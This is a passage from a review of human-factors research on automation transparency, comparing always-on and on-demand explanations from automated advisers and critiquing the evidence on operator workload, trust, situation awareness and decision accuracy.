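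One group of students saw only the current state of the robot's resources, such as its battery and communications. A second group also saw coloured zones marking hazards and favourable ground, which explained why the resources were changing. A third group saw all of this plus predictions of the resources and signs of uncertainty. The groups' average workload ratings were 38.1, 37.2 and 41.4 out of 100, and the differences were not significant. A second rating, taken during the task, also showed no effect.

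With only 15 students in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points, so the true difference between two groups would have to be about 18 points for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Boyce and colleagues describe the results as better suited to a pilot study.

The students' comments suggest that workload may also have failed to rise because the third group stopped paying attention to most of the display. When asked which parts of the display they had found useful, 11 of the 15 students in the second group named the zones. In the third group, only three named the zones and none named the predictions, while 12 named the basic resource icon. Information that people ignore adds little to their workload but also does little to help them, so a flat workload score can mean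 either that an explanation is easy to use or that people are ignoring it.

Spoken explanations are harder to ignore. For *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021) built a fishing game to imitate the work of a tactical coordinator on a US Navy patrol aircraft, who directs the crew while listening to reports from several people. Players had to catch particular fish using five drones. Three reported on the size, pattern and movement of the fish, and the player gave spoken orders to the other two. A sea monster moved around the board and jammed the drones' sensors.

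Each of the 45 players worked with one of three levels of transparency. If a drone could not drop its line, the lowest level showed only "Error". The middle level named the type of error, and the highest also gave the reason, such as having run out of the right bait.

Workload was significantly higher at the highest transparency level than at the lowest, especially for mental demand and time pressure. The paper says transparency "negatively impacted" workload, meaning that workload rose. Neither fishing performance nor situation awareness improved significantly.

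Bond and colleagues think the players were overloaded with information. The drones produced a steady stream of long messages, and players had to wait for a gap to give an order. A player can look away from a bar graph, but a player listening for one message has to hear the others too.

Still, the game does not show overload in the stricter sense, because players with the most information felt busier but did not catch significantly fewer of the right fish. In de Waard's terms, they may have kept up by trying harder. Each group had only 14 to 16 players, and almost nobody caught all the fish in a round, so the game may have been too hard to reveal a difference. Bond and colleagues recommend keeping transparency low or letting the user choose the level until there is more research, but they did not test letting users choose.

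### What these tasks have in common

The bar graphs in the vehicle task spare the operator a calculation needed for the decision. The students watching the robot had no decision to make, so an explanation could save them less work. The drone messages saved players from working out why an order had failed, but workload still rose. An explanation that saves people some thinking can still raise their workload if it arrives while they are trying to do something else.

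Each mission in the vehicle task is also a separate problem, and the map doesn't change while someone studies a graph. Gegoff and colleagues gave students up to 60 seconds for each mission, and correct decisions took less than 20 seconds on average, so most students had time to read. An air traffic controller who spends another four seconds on an explanation may have several other aircraft to watch in that time, and neither decision time nor a workload rating would show what the controller missed.

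Tatasciore and colleagues, the research group behind the vehicle task, also tested it under more pressure. They found that high time pressure and a second task without automation both made people use the advice less accurately, and that more transparency did not prevent either effect. A display that helps in calm conditions may therefore still leave operators less accurate when they are busy, which is when overload is most likely.

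Most of the people in these experiments were also novices. Twelve of the 17 papers in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used people without expertise in the job, often students. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, the students trained for 35 minutes before their first set of missions.

Inexperience could bias the results in either direction. Novices have to learn how to read the display, so early results may understate its benefits. Tatasciore and colleagues also mention unpublished data in which the detailed screen helped people more if they were better at staying focused on relevant information. But novices have the most to gain from a graph that does the calculation for them. An experienced operator may see at a glance that a plan is sound, in which case the graph saves little work.

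## What happens when trained operators get always-on explanations?

Always-on explanations can still help people who know the job well. In simulator studies, ship navigators had better situation awareness with them, nuclear crews performed better with them for some kinds of automation, and airline pilots checked the automation's advice less often. Researchers at a US Army laboratory, however, reported that an always-on panel raised aviators' workload and lowered their situation awareness, and they recommended explaining on demand. But the data in their own tables contradict much of that conclusion, and none of the aviators tried an on-demand display.

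### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole power plant. In the first two, the displays revealed automation that acts on individual components, including controllers, protections, automatic programs, and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The results of both supported transparency.

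Automation such as an interlock is easy to overlook. If a pump won't start, it may be broken or an interlock may be blocking it, and a crew that can't see the interlock has to work out which. If a display shows the interlock, they don't have to investigate.

In the third experiment, the automation had a larger role. It carried out the steps of operating procedures, and separate displays showed what this software agent was doing. The benefits did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn designers not to assume that because transparency helps with components, it also helps with agents.

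The result of the third experiment is hard to interpret because the experiment differed from the others in two ways. The agent did more than an interlock does, and its information appeared on separate displays. Crews may have had trouble following the agent, or they may just have had one more place to look. An agent's display may also save less work, because it shows steps that the crew no longer carry out.

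Transparency may do harm as well as fail to help. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) say in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that it can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. As evidence they cite a 2009 experiment at HAMMLAB, a nuclear research simulator in Norway, and refer readers to the 2019 paper for it. They probably mean the third experiment, since the results of the other two favoured transparency.

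Skraaning and colleagues also describe what can happen when automation gives no explanations. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. The company expected it to work without pilots' help, and left it out of the flight manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS and the pilots fought a system they could not see. An on-demand explanation would have been little use to them, because people can't ask about automation they don't know is there.

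Skraaning and colleagues want designers to test each display choice with people in realistic conditions, and they don't conclude that displays should reveal everything. For example, they see little reason to add explanations to electronic stability control in cars, which corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year.

Realistic tests matter because laboratory findings may not carry over to complex work. In research on how much to automate, for example, a model based on earlier studies predicts that more automation improves routine performance but makes things worse when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) considered the evidence for this model weak in complex work, so they tested its predictions with licensed nuclear crews carrying out realistic procedures.

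### Ship navigators reading a collision-avoidance display

Autonomous ships would give navigators a new job, which Van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes as supervising a ship remotely and taking over when necessary. To do this, they need to understand how the ship's software plans to avoid a collision.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from such a system at four levels of transparency. The doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that situation awareness was better when the display showed more, and that transparency also affected task performance but not mental workload.

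The researchers' design process may have helped. They observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn how they avoid collisions and apply the international rules for doing so, then refined the design in workshops with five navigators. The information therefore matched the questions a navigator would ask about the traffic, unlike in some displays that show how an algorithm works.

The navigators also had no task other than interpreting the display. The experiment shows that experienced people can take in a detailed explanation without finding the work harder, but it did not test whether they could do so while answering the radio or supervising a second ship.

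### Airline pilots choosing where to divert

In the NASA study *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues put 12 airline pilots at a simulated ground station. All but one had more than 10,000 flight hours. In each of six scenarios, the pilots had little time to find somewhere to land six aircraft whose planned destinations were unavailable. An automated planner recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft.

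The planner's pop-up window had three versions. The baseline version gave only the recommendation and basic facts such as the runway's length and distance. The second added the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt, such as 55 per cent. The third also gave reasons based on the route, the approach and the landing.

This information appeared automatically for the recommended airport, but pilots had to ask for the planner's assessment of any other airport. They also had to open menus to see the weather reports and approach charts behind a recommendation. The design was therefore partly always-on and partly on-demand.

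The always-on part changed how often pilots used the rest. With the baseline version, they opened the weather report or chart to verify 61 to 65 per cent of recommendations. With the other two versions, they did so for 28 to 44 per cent. They also became more selective about considering other airports:

| Best available option | Recommendation only | With chance of success | With chance and reasons |
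|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (80 to 100% chance of success) | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High risk (40 to 65% chance of success) | 73% | 76% | 78% |

*Share of recommendations for which pilots looked into other airports*

When pilots could not see the chance of success, they looked for alternatives equally often whether or not an aircraft was in serious trouble. When they could see it, they looked half as often for low-risk aircraft and just as often as before for high-risk ones. They seem to have used this single always-on number to decide when requesting more information was worth the time.

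Showing the reasons made almost no further difference to what pilots did. Pilots gave the highest trust ratings when the reasons were displayed, but they checked about as often as when they saw only the number. A designer who measured only trust would have overestimated how much the longer explanation changed pilots' behavior.

Sadler and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that transparency also led pilots to agree with the planner more often, but the effect was not statistically significant. Pilots accepted between 73 and 95 per cent of recommendations in every condition, which left little room for an increase.

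The study had no workload questionnaire, so less checking is only indirect evidence of less work. Checking less may also have been unsafe. The recommended airport was always the best one the planner could find, so the results can't show whether pilots who checked less would have noticed a bad recommendation.

In interviews afterwards, the pilots most often asked for fewer menus. Many wanted the weather at nearby airports to stay on the screen and the charts for the recommended airport to appear with the recommendation. These are the preferences of only 12 pilots, but they had just had to fetch information under time pressure.

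### The Army aviators and their extra panel

The Army study put people under a different kind of pressure. Vogl and colleagues asked 24 aviators, who had flown for about 2,590 hours on average, to do four tasks at once on a computer:

- press the matching joystick button within five seconds when one of four lights came on
- listen for their own call sign and set the radio as instructed
- use the joystick to keep a drifting circle on a central square
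- keep two draining fuel tanks near 2,000 units by switching pumps, which sometimes failed

Automation could take over any of these tasks and do it about as well as a novice or slightly better. The researchers had calculated a workload score for each of 192 combinations of task demands, so the system could estimate a pilot's workload from what was happening on the screen, without measuring anything about the pilot. The system chose a task to take over when the estimate rose above an upper threshold, and one to give back when it fell below a lower threshold.

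In the transparent condition, a panel on the right of the screen plotted the estimated workload against the two thresholds. It also let pilots change, within limits, how the system made its decisions. In the opaque condition, pilots saw only the switches for turning automation on and off.

The panel thus explained when the system would act but, as Vogl and colleagues describe it, not why the system had chosen the fuel task over the radio or whether the automation was doing the task well. It also differed from the other explanations here because it showed the Army pilots an estimate of how busy they were, whereas the NASA pilots saw how likely an aircraft was to land safely.

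The researchers also varied how tasks passed between the pilot and the system. With voluntary handover, a switch turned red to suggest handing over a task or green to suggest taking one back, and the pilot decided. With forced handover, the system transferred the task itself and the pilot could not reverse it. Each pilot worked for ten minutes with each of the four combinations of display and handover.

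Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload (η² = .35) and lowered situation awareness (η² = .29), and that it had no reliable effect on trust. The statistic η² measures the size of an effect from 0 to 1, and researchers usually call anything above about .14 large. The detailed results, averaged here over the two kinds of handover, look quite different:

| Measure | Opaque | Transparent | Significant difference? |
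|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Workload rating during the task (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | No |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Score for responding to lights (0 to 100) | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Awareness: perception (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.63 | No |
| Awareness: comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Awareness: projection (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |
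| Return looks to the drifting circle | 3.6 | 2.9 | Yes |

### Did the panel raise workload?

The pilots' NASA-TLX workload ratings differed by less than half a point between conditions, and the ratings they gave every 30 seconds during the task were also almost the same.

According to the study's summary, the panel made pilots worse at multitasking and monitoring the lights, but the results table shows they were better at both. The confusion may have arisen because Vogl and colleagues reversed the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload. This is why the original table shows multitasking efficiency as about −0.63 with the opaque display and −0.80 with the transparent one. The lower score for the transparent display means less workload, but the text treats it as a sign of more.

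An earlier description of the same software, *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024), supports this interpretation for the lights. Its scoring formula gives faster responses higher scores. The 2.3-point advantage is small, however, and would correspond to about a tenth of a second in response time if the score depended on speed alone.

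The effect size of .35 comes from a different analysis, in which the researchers used principal components analysis to combine ten measures before testing them. This method finds patterns in the measures but gives each pattern an arbitrary direction, so a higher combined score need not mean more workload unless someone sets the direction by hand. The test is good evidence that the panel changed something about how pilots worked, but it does not reliably show that the work became harder.

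With the panel on the screen, pilots looked back less often at the drifting circle and the fuel display, as one would expect if the panel was drawing their attention away. But they performed about as well, with an average score for the circle of just over 79 in both conditions.

### Did it lower situation awareness?

The researchers measured situation awareness with SAGAT, freezing the simulation and asking the pilots questions about it. Pilots scored lower on comprehension with the panel (0.70) than without it (0.78), but they were much better at predicting what would happen next.

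The study is inconsistent about whether transparent or opaque displays better support projection. Its summary says that opaque displays gave better comprehension and projection, but a table defining the statistical measures says that transparency supports projection. The conclusion says that transparency supports projection, then gives the advantage to opaque displays in the next sentence. The scores match the summary's claim about comprehension but not its claim about projection.

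Even the large gain in projection calls for caution. In the opaque condition with forced handover, the average score was 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.41. Those figures fit a group in which 5 of the 24 pilots scored 1 and the other 19 scored 0. Scores in the other three conditions were far less extreme, so the questions may not have been comparable. With voluntary handover, where this problem doesn't arise, the average score was still higher with the transparent display (0.54 versus 0.36).

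Vogl and colleagues rank the opaque display with voluntary handover as best for awareness and the transparent display with forced handover as worst. However, a simple average of the three awareness scores puts both transparent conditions first, at about 0.65, ahead of the opaque display with voluntary handover (0.57) and forced handover (0.51). This average treats the three kinds of awareness as equally important, which they may not be in a cockpit, but the scores give little support for a general loss of awareness.

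### Voluntary and forced handover

The case for voluntary handover is clearer, though weaker than presented in the study. Either method could plausibly be better. A pilot who approves each change knows what is coming, but has to stop and decide. Forced handover removes that decision and can act as a safety net when a pilot is overwhelmed or incapacitated, but it can also leave the pilot unsure who is doing what.

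In the experiment, the choice of method had no significant effect on overall workload (η² = .07). Pilots did much better on the radio task with voluntary handover, averaging 69 against 44. Their comprehension scores were also higher, at about 0.84 against 0.64.

Memory may explain part of the improvement in comprehension. One question was about which tasks the automation had recently been doing, and people are likely to remember switches they pressed themselves. Pilots' scores for perception, another kind of awareness, were lower with voluntary handover (0.56 against 0.64).

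Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handover led to better-calibrated trust. Their combined measure of trust changed (η² = .34), but answers to the trust questionnaire did not change significantly. The only individual measure that changed significantly was the share of looking time pilots spent on the fuel task while the automation was running it. This fell from about 26 per cent with forced handover to 13 per cent with voluntary handover.

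The researchers interpret less looking as more trust. But with forced handover, the system could hand the fuel task back at any moment, so a sensible pilot would keep checking it however much they trusted the automation. The study also can't show that trust was well calibrated, because the automation's reliability never changed.

For aircraft, Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handover by default and forced handover in emergencies, such as an imminent collision. In those cases, they want the system to justify what it did and give the pilot a quick way to retake control. The recommendation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it in any emergencies.

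### Does the Army study support explaining on demand?

Vogl and colleagues advise against showing explanations continuously in busy phases of flight. They would provide them only in training, in quieter periods, or when the pilot asks. This reverses the emphasis of the laboratory's earlier literature review, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), which called for automation that gives pilots clear explanations of its actions, particularly when control passes between the pilot and the system.

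The experiment provides little support for the new advice, though the advice may be right. Pilots either had the panel or did not, and they could not choose to open it. The results can't show how often pilots would have asked for it, whether they would have asked at useful moments, or how much asking would have distracted them from the four tasks. Answering those questions requires experiments in which people can request the panel.

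Voluntary handover is also a poor proxy for an on-demand explanation. Both give the pilot a choice, but accepting a handover removes a task, while opening an explanation adds something to read.

Several of the recommendations go beyond what the researchers tested. The researchers advise against continuously displaying the automation's confidence, but the panel they tested showed workload and thresholds. They also distinguish between training and operations, and between busy and quiet phases of flight, but did not compare them. The panel included controls as well as information, so even its measured effects may not come from the explanation alone.

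The task was also very different from flying. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues say that an advantage of the software is that non-pilots can learn it easily, so the aviators' experience may have made little difference. Each aviator had the panel for 20 minutes of the main experiment. In the vehicle task, the benefits of a detailed screen appeared only after practice, so a longer study might have given different results. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that 24 is a small sample and that the findings need testing in better simulators and real aircraft.

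The study does raise a concern about attention, because pilots looked back at their tasks less often when the explanation panel was present. In the forced condition, they could not even overrule the handovers the panel explained. A designer could reasonably leave such a panel off the main display without concluding that all explanations should be available only on demand.

### When an explanation helps an experienced operator

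These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest if we take the Army results from the tables. Some real differences remain, such as between the two kinds of nuclear automation. No experiment has isolated the cause of these differences, but three conditions probably matter.

The most obvious difference between the studies is in the operators' competing tasks. The navigators could give the display their full attention, while the Army pilots also had to attend to lights that went out after five seconds and a circle that drifted constantly. The NASA pilots were responsible for six aircraft but dealt with them in a set order, so they could finish reading about one before turning to the next.

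Time pressure makes it harder to find time to read an explanation, but does not by itself make the explanation a burden. The stated chance of success seems to have helped the NASA pilots because they were in a hurry. They could read it in one sentence and then skip a search through several menus. The longer list of reasons did not save them any further checking.

This suggests that the distinction that best fits the results is whether the explanation replaces work or adds something to monitor. Showing an interlock can replace an investigation, and showing a landing probability can replace a search for other airports. A separate display for a procedure-running agent and a moving plot of the pilot's own workload both add something to monitor.

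Researchers could test this with the Army's software. One panel might identify a failed fuel pump and show how long the tank's fuel will last, which pilots would otherwise have to work out. A second panel of the same size might plot the workload estimate. Pilots would use each panel with one task running and then with all four. If the fuel panel still helped with four tasks and the workload plot did not, designers would have reason to focus less on the number of explanations on the screen and more on the work each one saves the operator.

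## What happens when operators must ask for an explanation?

In experiments with uncrewed vehicles, people who had to ask for explanations did so on 39 to 68 per cent of decisions. In some comparisons, they trusted the automation slightly more when they could choose whether to see an explanation, but there is no good evidence that they made better decisions. They mostly asked when a task looked hard, but the automation can also give wrong advice on tasks that look easy.

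### Asking for explanations or stepping through all of them

Vered and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the reasons for a planner's advice. "Demand-driven" explanations let people open only the parts they wanted, while "sequential" explanations required them to go through every part in a fixed order.

An early version of this work appeared in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), the proceedings of a workshop organised by Madumal, Singh and colleagues. Thirty-six students used various uncrewed vehicles to watch over sites on land and at sea. In each scenario, an automated planner recommended two plans, and the student picked the better one or rejected both. The explanation had three parts, modelled on Endsley's definition of situation awareness: the planner's input facts, its inferences from them, and its predictions.

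| Measure | On request | Step by step | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.0% | 50.6% | .31 |
| Response time (probably seconds) | 55.5 | 65.0 | .04 |
| Trust rating | 4.04 | 3.66 | .01 |
| Usability rating | 2.23 | 2.13 | .25 |

Students who could choose were about 15 per cent faster and trusted the planner more. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. If the students were in two groups of 18, choice could plausibly have lowered accuracy by as much as 12 points or raised it by as much as 21, so the experiment doesn't show that the two methods are equally accurate. Accuracy was also low in both conditions, given that random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time.

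The researchers also report in the workshop paper that explanations on request reduced workload, but they give no measure of workload. They may have inferred this from the faster responses, though people can work quickly and still find the work tiring.

In their 2020 journal article, Vered and colleagues again report more trust when explanations were given on request, with equal or sometimes better performance. Tatasciore and colleagues say that people in that study asked for the more detailed information on 68 per cent of trials, decided faster and were about as accurate.

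However, neither version compares requests with an always-on display. An operator with an always-on display can glance at one line and ignore the rest, while the step-through made people open every part for every decision. The gain in speed may therefore come from removing the compulsory steps, which a screen showing all three parts at once would also do. The results favour letting people skip explanations over making them open every part, but don't show whether explanations work better on request or always on display.

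A driving study comes closer to that comparison, though it used speech instead of a display. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) reports a test of 30 people in a simulated car that drove itself but sometimes asked the driver to take over. One voice agent announced what was about to happen and gave the reason only if the driver asked. The other gave the announcement and the reason together. Every driver used both agents. The agents' information was always accurate for some drivers and accurate 67 per cent of the time for others.

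Drivers found the on-demand agent more natural to talk to and thought it responded faster. With that agent, drivers who had accurate information obeyed more of the requests to take over than drivers who had inaccurate information. Taylor and colleagues report no such difference for the agent that explained everything at once. Drivers might have been better able to tell how reliable the on-demand agent was, but 30 people are too few to settle this. With either agent, drivers who had accurate information also took over sooner.

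### A choice between two screens

Tatasciore and colleagues ran the only experiments that compare a request button with both a sparse screen and a detailed, always-on screen. Student participants did the vehicle task with all three designs, and the Recommender was right on 80 per cent of missions.

In a pilot study, people had been more reluctant to choose the detailed screen than expected, so the researchers made asking for the graphs as easy as they could. The graphs appeared without delay and added no significant clutter, although on real equipment they might appear more slowly and clutter the screen. Students still left them closed on most missions.

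| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| When they could choose | Before the advice appeared | At any time while deciding |
| Missions with the detailed screen | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 (16.4%) | 21 (23.9%) |
| Students who always chose it | 4 (5.5%) | 12 (13.6%) |
| Students who varied | 57 (78.1%) | 55 (62.5%) |

Across the two experiments, 49 of the 161 students (about 30 per cent) either always asked for an explanation or never did, so they were not choosing case by case. The others asked on a little under half of their missions.

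Difficulty strongly influenced those choices. In the first experiment, missions for which students chose the detailed screen had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the rest (d = 1.03, a large difference). In the second experiment, 63 per cent of those who had asked for an explanation at least once said afterwards that they had decided based on difficulty. For instance, they asked when several map conditions affected the scores or when the weights were hard to combine.

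A larger penalty for mistakes did not clearly change how often students asked for an explanation. In the first experiment, some missions carried a red "High" risk label, and choosing the wrong vehicle on those missions took more from the student's cash bonus, which could reach 30 Australian dollars. Students asked on 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also no more accurate on the high-risk missions.

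Tatasciore and colleagues doubt that the stakes were too low to matter, because the same payment scheme had made people check advice more in an earlier experiment on a similar task. But losing part of a bonus is very different from losing an aircraft. If operators behaved like these students, designers could not rely on them to ask for explanations when a mistake would do the most harm.

### Accuracy, trust and workload

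In both experiments, students accepted more correct advice when they had the choice than when they had only the sparse screen. In the first, their hit rate was 91 per cent with the choice, 88 per cent with the sparse screen and 92 per cent with the detailed one. The choice did not significantly improve their correct rejection rate or their sensitivity in either experiment.

In the first experiment, the choice also made students more inclined to agree with the Recommender than the sparse screen did. Response bias (c) was −0.30 with the sparse screen, −0.42 with the choice and −0.48 with the detailed screen, which always showed the graphs. The choice seems to have had much the same effect as the detailed screen. Students accepted more good advice but did not catch more bad advice.

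These results count against the researchers' prediction that people would read requested explanations more carefully and so reject more wrong advice.

Trust did not differ in the first experiment. In the second, students trusted the Recommender slightly more with the choice than with the sparse screen (d = 0.24). The detailed screen raised trust by almost as much (d = 0.21), but that result narrowly missed significance. Trust was no higher with the choice than with the detailed screen, so the small gain may come from having the details available, and control over them may add little.

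Workload rose only in the first experiment, where students rated the block with choices as harder than the block without them, even though it had half as many missions. Tatasciore and colleagues think the way they measured workload may explain the difference between the experiments, because only the second had a separate block for each screen and a rating after every mission. The overall test in the second experiment was also borderline (p = .050), so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

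How the choice is offered may also matter. In the first experiment, students had to choose a screen before every mission. In the second, the sparse screen appeared by default, and students could forget about the button. Students in the first experiment also had to confirm the screen before each mission in the block without choices, so the extra work was probably in deciding rather than clicking. If so, operators would find an optional button less tiring than a prompt to decide every time whether they want an explanation. No experiment has compared the two directly.

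Tatasciore and colleagues are cautious about their results. In the first experiment, even the always-on graphs did not improve sensitivity, so a button that opened them was unlikely to help much. This is less of a problem in the second experiment, where the estimated benefit of the graphs was closer to that in the group's earlier work. Every student also used all three designs, so being able to choose when to see the graphs in one block may have changed how they used the fixed screens in the others.

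The experiments also can't show whether asking helped on the missions where students asked. Those missions were probably harder, so students might have made more mistakes on them even if the graphs were useful. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore hesitate to say that students asked too rarely. They expect people to ask more often when the automation is less reliable, and experts might use the button differently from students still learning the task.

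### What made people ask expert systems for explanations

Long before these experiments, researchers had studied requests for explanations from expert systems. These programs, also called knowledge-based systems, give advice by applying rules and facts from a specialist field. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* traces computer-based explanations back to MYCIN, an early medical program. Designers then assumed that such systems should explain themselves, but had little theory about why anyone would use the explanations. The paper proposes that requests depend on the user's expertise, the type of explanation available and whether the user agrees with the system.

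Mao and Benbasat (2000), in *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, had people think aloud while using a financial analysis program. People asked for explanations when the output seemed anomalous and they had trouble making sense of it. Gregor and Benbasat, in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the wider research and found that people also ask when they want to learn or lack a particular piece of knowledge that the problem requires.

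This is encouraging for on-demand designs because it means people don't ask at random. But an anomaly prompts a request only if the user recognises it as one, which takes some knowledge of what the output should look like.

Effort also affects whether people request explanations. Everett (1994), in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, gave 260 students a simulated expert system for matching products to manufacturing processes. Explanations appeared automatically for some students, while others had to request them. Everett concluded that even a single keystroke may affect whether a person views an explanation. A keystroke takes almost no time, so this seems to reflect a general tendency to avoid effort. Everett also thought the keystroke could indirectly change how adequate people judged the system to be, presumably because they judged it without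 seeing its explanations.

Gregor and Benbasat concluded that people don't use explanations that take too much effort to get. They recommend showing explanations automatically, if designers can do so unobtrusively, or providing them through a link. They also recommend explaining the specific case rather than the system in general.

The content of the explanation mattered to Everett's students too. Some explanations gave facts, some traced the program's steps, and some justified its conclusion. Students' opinions of the system depended heavily on whether it offered justifications, which also affected how easy they found it to use. An operator who opens an explanation and finds only a list of steps might be less inclined to open the next one, although Everett didn't test that.

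### Novices and experts ask for different things

*The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (2006) describes an experiment in which 146 insolvency professionals (64 partners or managers and 82 less senior staff) worked on a complex case with a fully functioning expert system. While users were entering information, the system could explain how the pieces of evidence were related. After it made a recommendation, it could explain that recommendation.

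The less experienced professionals used explanations more before the recommendation and looked up more definitions and other basic knowledge, while the experts used explanations more after it and were more interested in procedures. A button beside the recommendation would therefore suit the experts better than the novices, who wanted help earlier.

Professionals followed the system's recommendations more often when explanations were available. Among the experts, those who used more of the explanations after the recommendation also followed it more. Following it more is good only if the recommendation is right. In the vehicle task, more explanation also made students more likely to agree.

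Mao and Benbasat also found that novices and experienced professionals differed in how much they used explanations and why. The request rates of 39 and 43 per cent come from students with less than an hour of instruction and 20 practice missions, so they are a poor guide to how often an air traffic controller would ask. The professionals in the expert-system studies knew the work, but those studies are also a limited guide because an insolvency case doesn't get worse while someone reads an explanation.

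### Do people know how much help they need?

An operator who has to ask must first judge that they need help. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, studied a similar judgement, about how much of a task to hand over to automation. Students had to pick out brief lines on a screen and brief tones in their earphones from slightly longer ones. An automated aid, which was right 90 per cent of the time, could help in several ways:

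- **Fully operator-controlled:** the student worked without the aid.
- **Mostly operator-controlled:** the student answered, then saw the aid's answer and could change their own.
- **Equal sharing:** the student took the lead for stimuli on the left, and the aid took the lead for those on the right.
- **Mostly machine-controlled:** the aid answered, and the student had three seconds to veto it.

In one experiment, 36 students could switch between these levels whenever they liked. In another, the researchers assigned 32 students to either the mostly operator-controlled or the mostly machine-controlled level. Thropp and colleagues concluded that students did better when assigned a level than when they could choose one. Average sensitivity (d′) for tones was 2.84 with an assigned level and 2.16 with a choice. For lines, it was 1.37 with an assigned level and 1.14 with a choice.

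This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two experiments used different students and the researchers did not test the difference between the experiments statistically. The averages also cover different sets of answers. For assigned students, they include only final answers, given after help from the aid, while for students with a choice, they also include answers given without that help. Part of the gap would therefore appear even if having a choice made no difference.

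The scores show that students used the aid badly in both experiments. Accepting all of its answers would have given a d′ of about 2.56 (z(0.90) − z(0.10)). On the lines, both groups scored only about half that, so they would have done better to let the aid answer every time.

Thropp and colleagues suggest three reasons why letting operators choose the level of automation might harm performance. Managing the level is extra work, operators may not realise they need more help, and they may prefer a way of working that isn't the most effective. All three could also apply to explanations. The evidence is indirect, though, because changing the level of automation changes who does the task, while opening an explanation leaves the task with the operator.

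### Hiding the advice as well as the explanation

In the second vehicle experiment, students already knew which vehicle the automation recommended when they pressed the button for an explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a stricter design that also hid the AI's advice, so that people had to think about the problem before they saw an answer.

The study's 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right about 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

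Two designs showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Three others were "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think for themselves. One required people to press a button to see the suggestion and explanation, another had them give their own answer first and then let them revise it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds. The table shows how people chose the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

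| Design | Correct | Followed the AI's error | Made a different error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 26% |
| No AI | 49% | – | – |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow its advice, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Over all the meals, people picked the right ingredient about equally often, 57 per cent of the time with cognitive forcing and 56 per cent when the suggestion appeared immediately. If cognitive forcing helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, people must have done slightly worse with it when the AI was right. A rough calculation from these averages gives about 67 per cent with cognitive forcing and 72 per cent without.

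These results are weak evidence about on-demand explanations in particular. The 48 per cent is an average across all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the button's own effect is unknown. The button also revealed the advice and the explanation together, so any benefit may have come from delaying the advice.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, though they did not like or trust them significantly less. People who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The forcing designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped others. When the AI was wrong, the first group's share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) rose from 2 to 11 per cent. The others' share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant change.

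Hiding advice until someone asks could suit a planner who has time to form a view first, but hiding a warning that two aircraft are about to come too close would be dangerous. Most operators in this field will see the advice before they decide whether to ask for an explanation, as the students in the second vehicle experiment did.

### The operator who has no reason to ask

The main objection to on-demand explanations is that people ask for them when a task looks hard or the output looks odd, but automation can also be wrong when the task looks easy and the output looks normal. For example, if the Recommender fails to account for the rain on a simple mission, its advice looks the same as usual, and the sign of the error is in a graph that the student has not opened.

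The vehicle experiments don't show whether students asked for explanations more often when the advice was wrong. In the first experiment, students chose a screen before the advice appeared, so nothing odd in the advice could have prompted them to ask. If requests were unrelated to errors, students would receive more than half of the wrong recommendations without an explanation.

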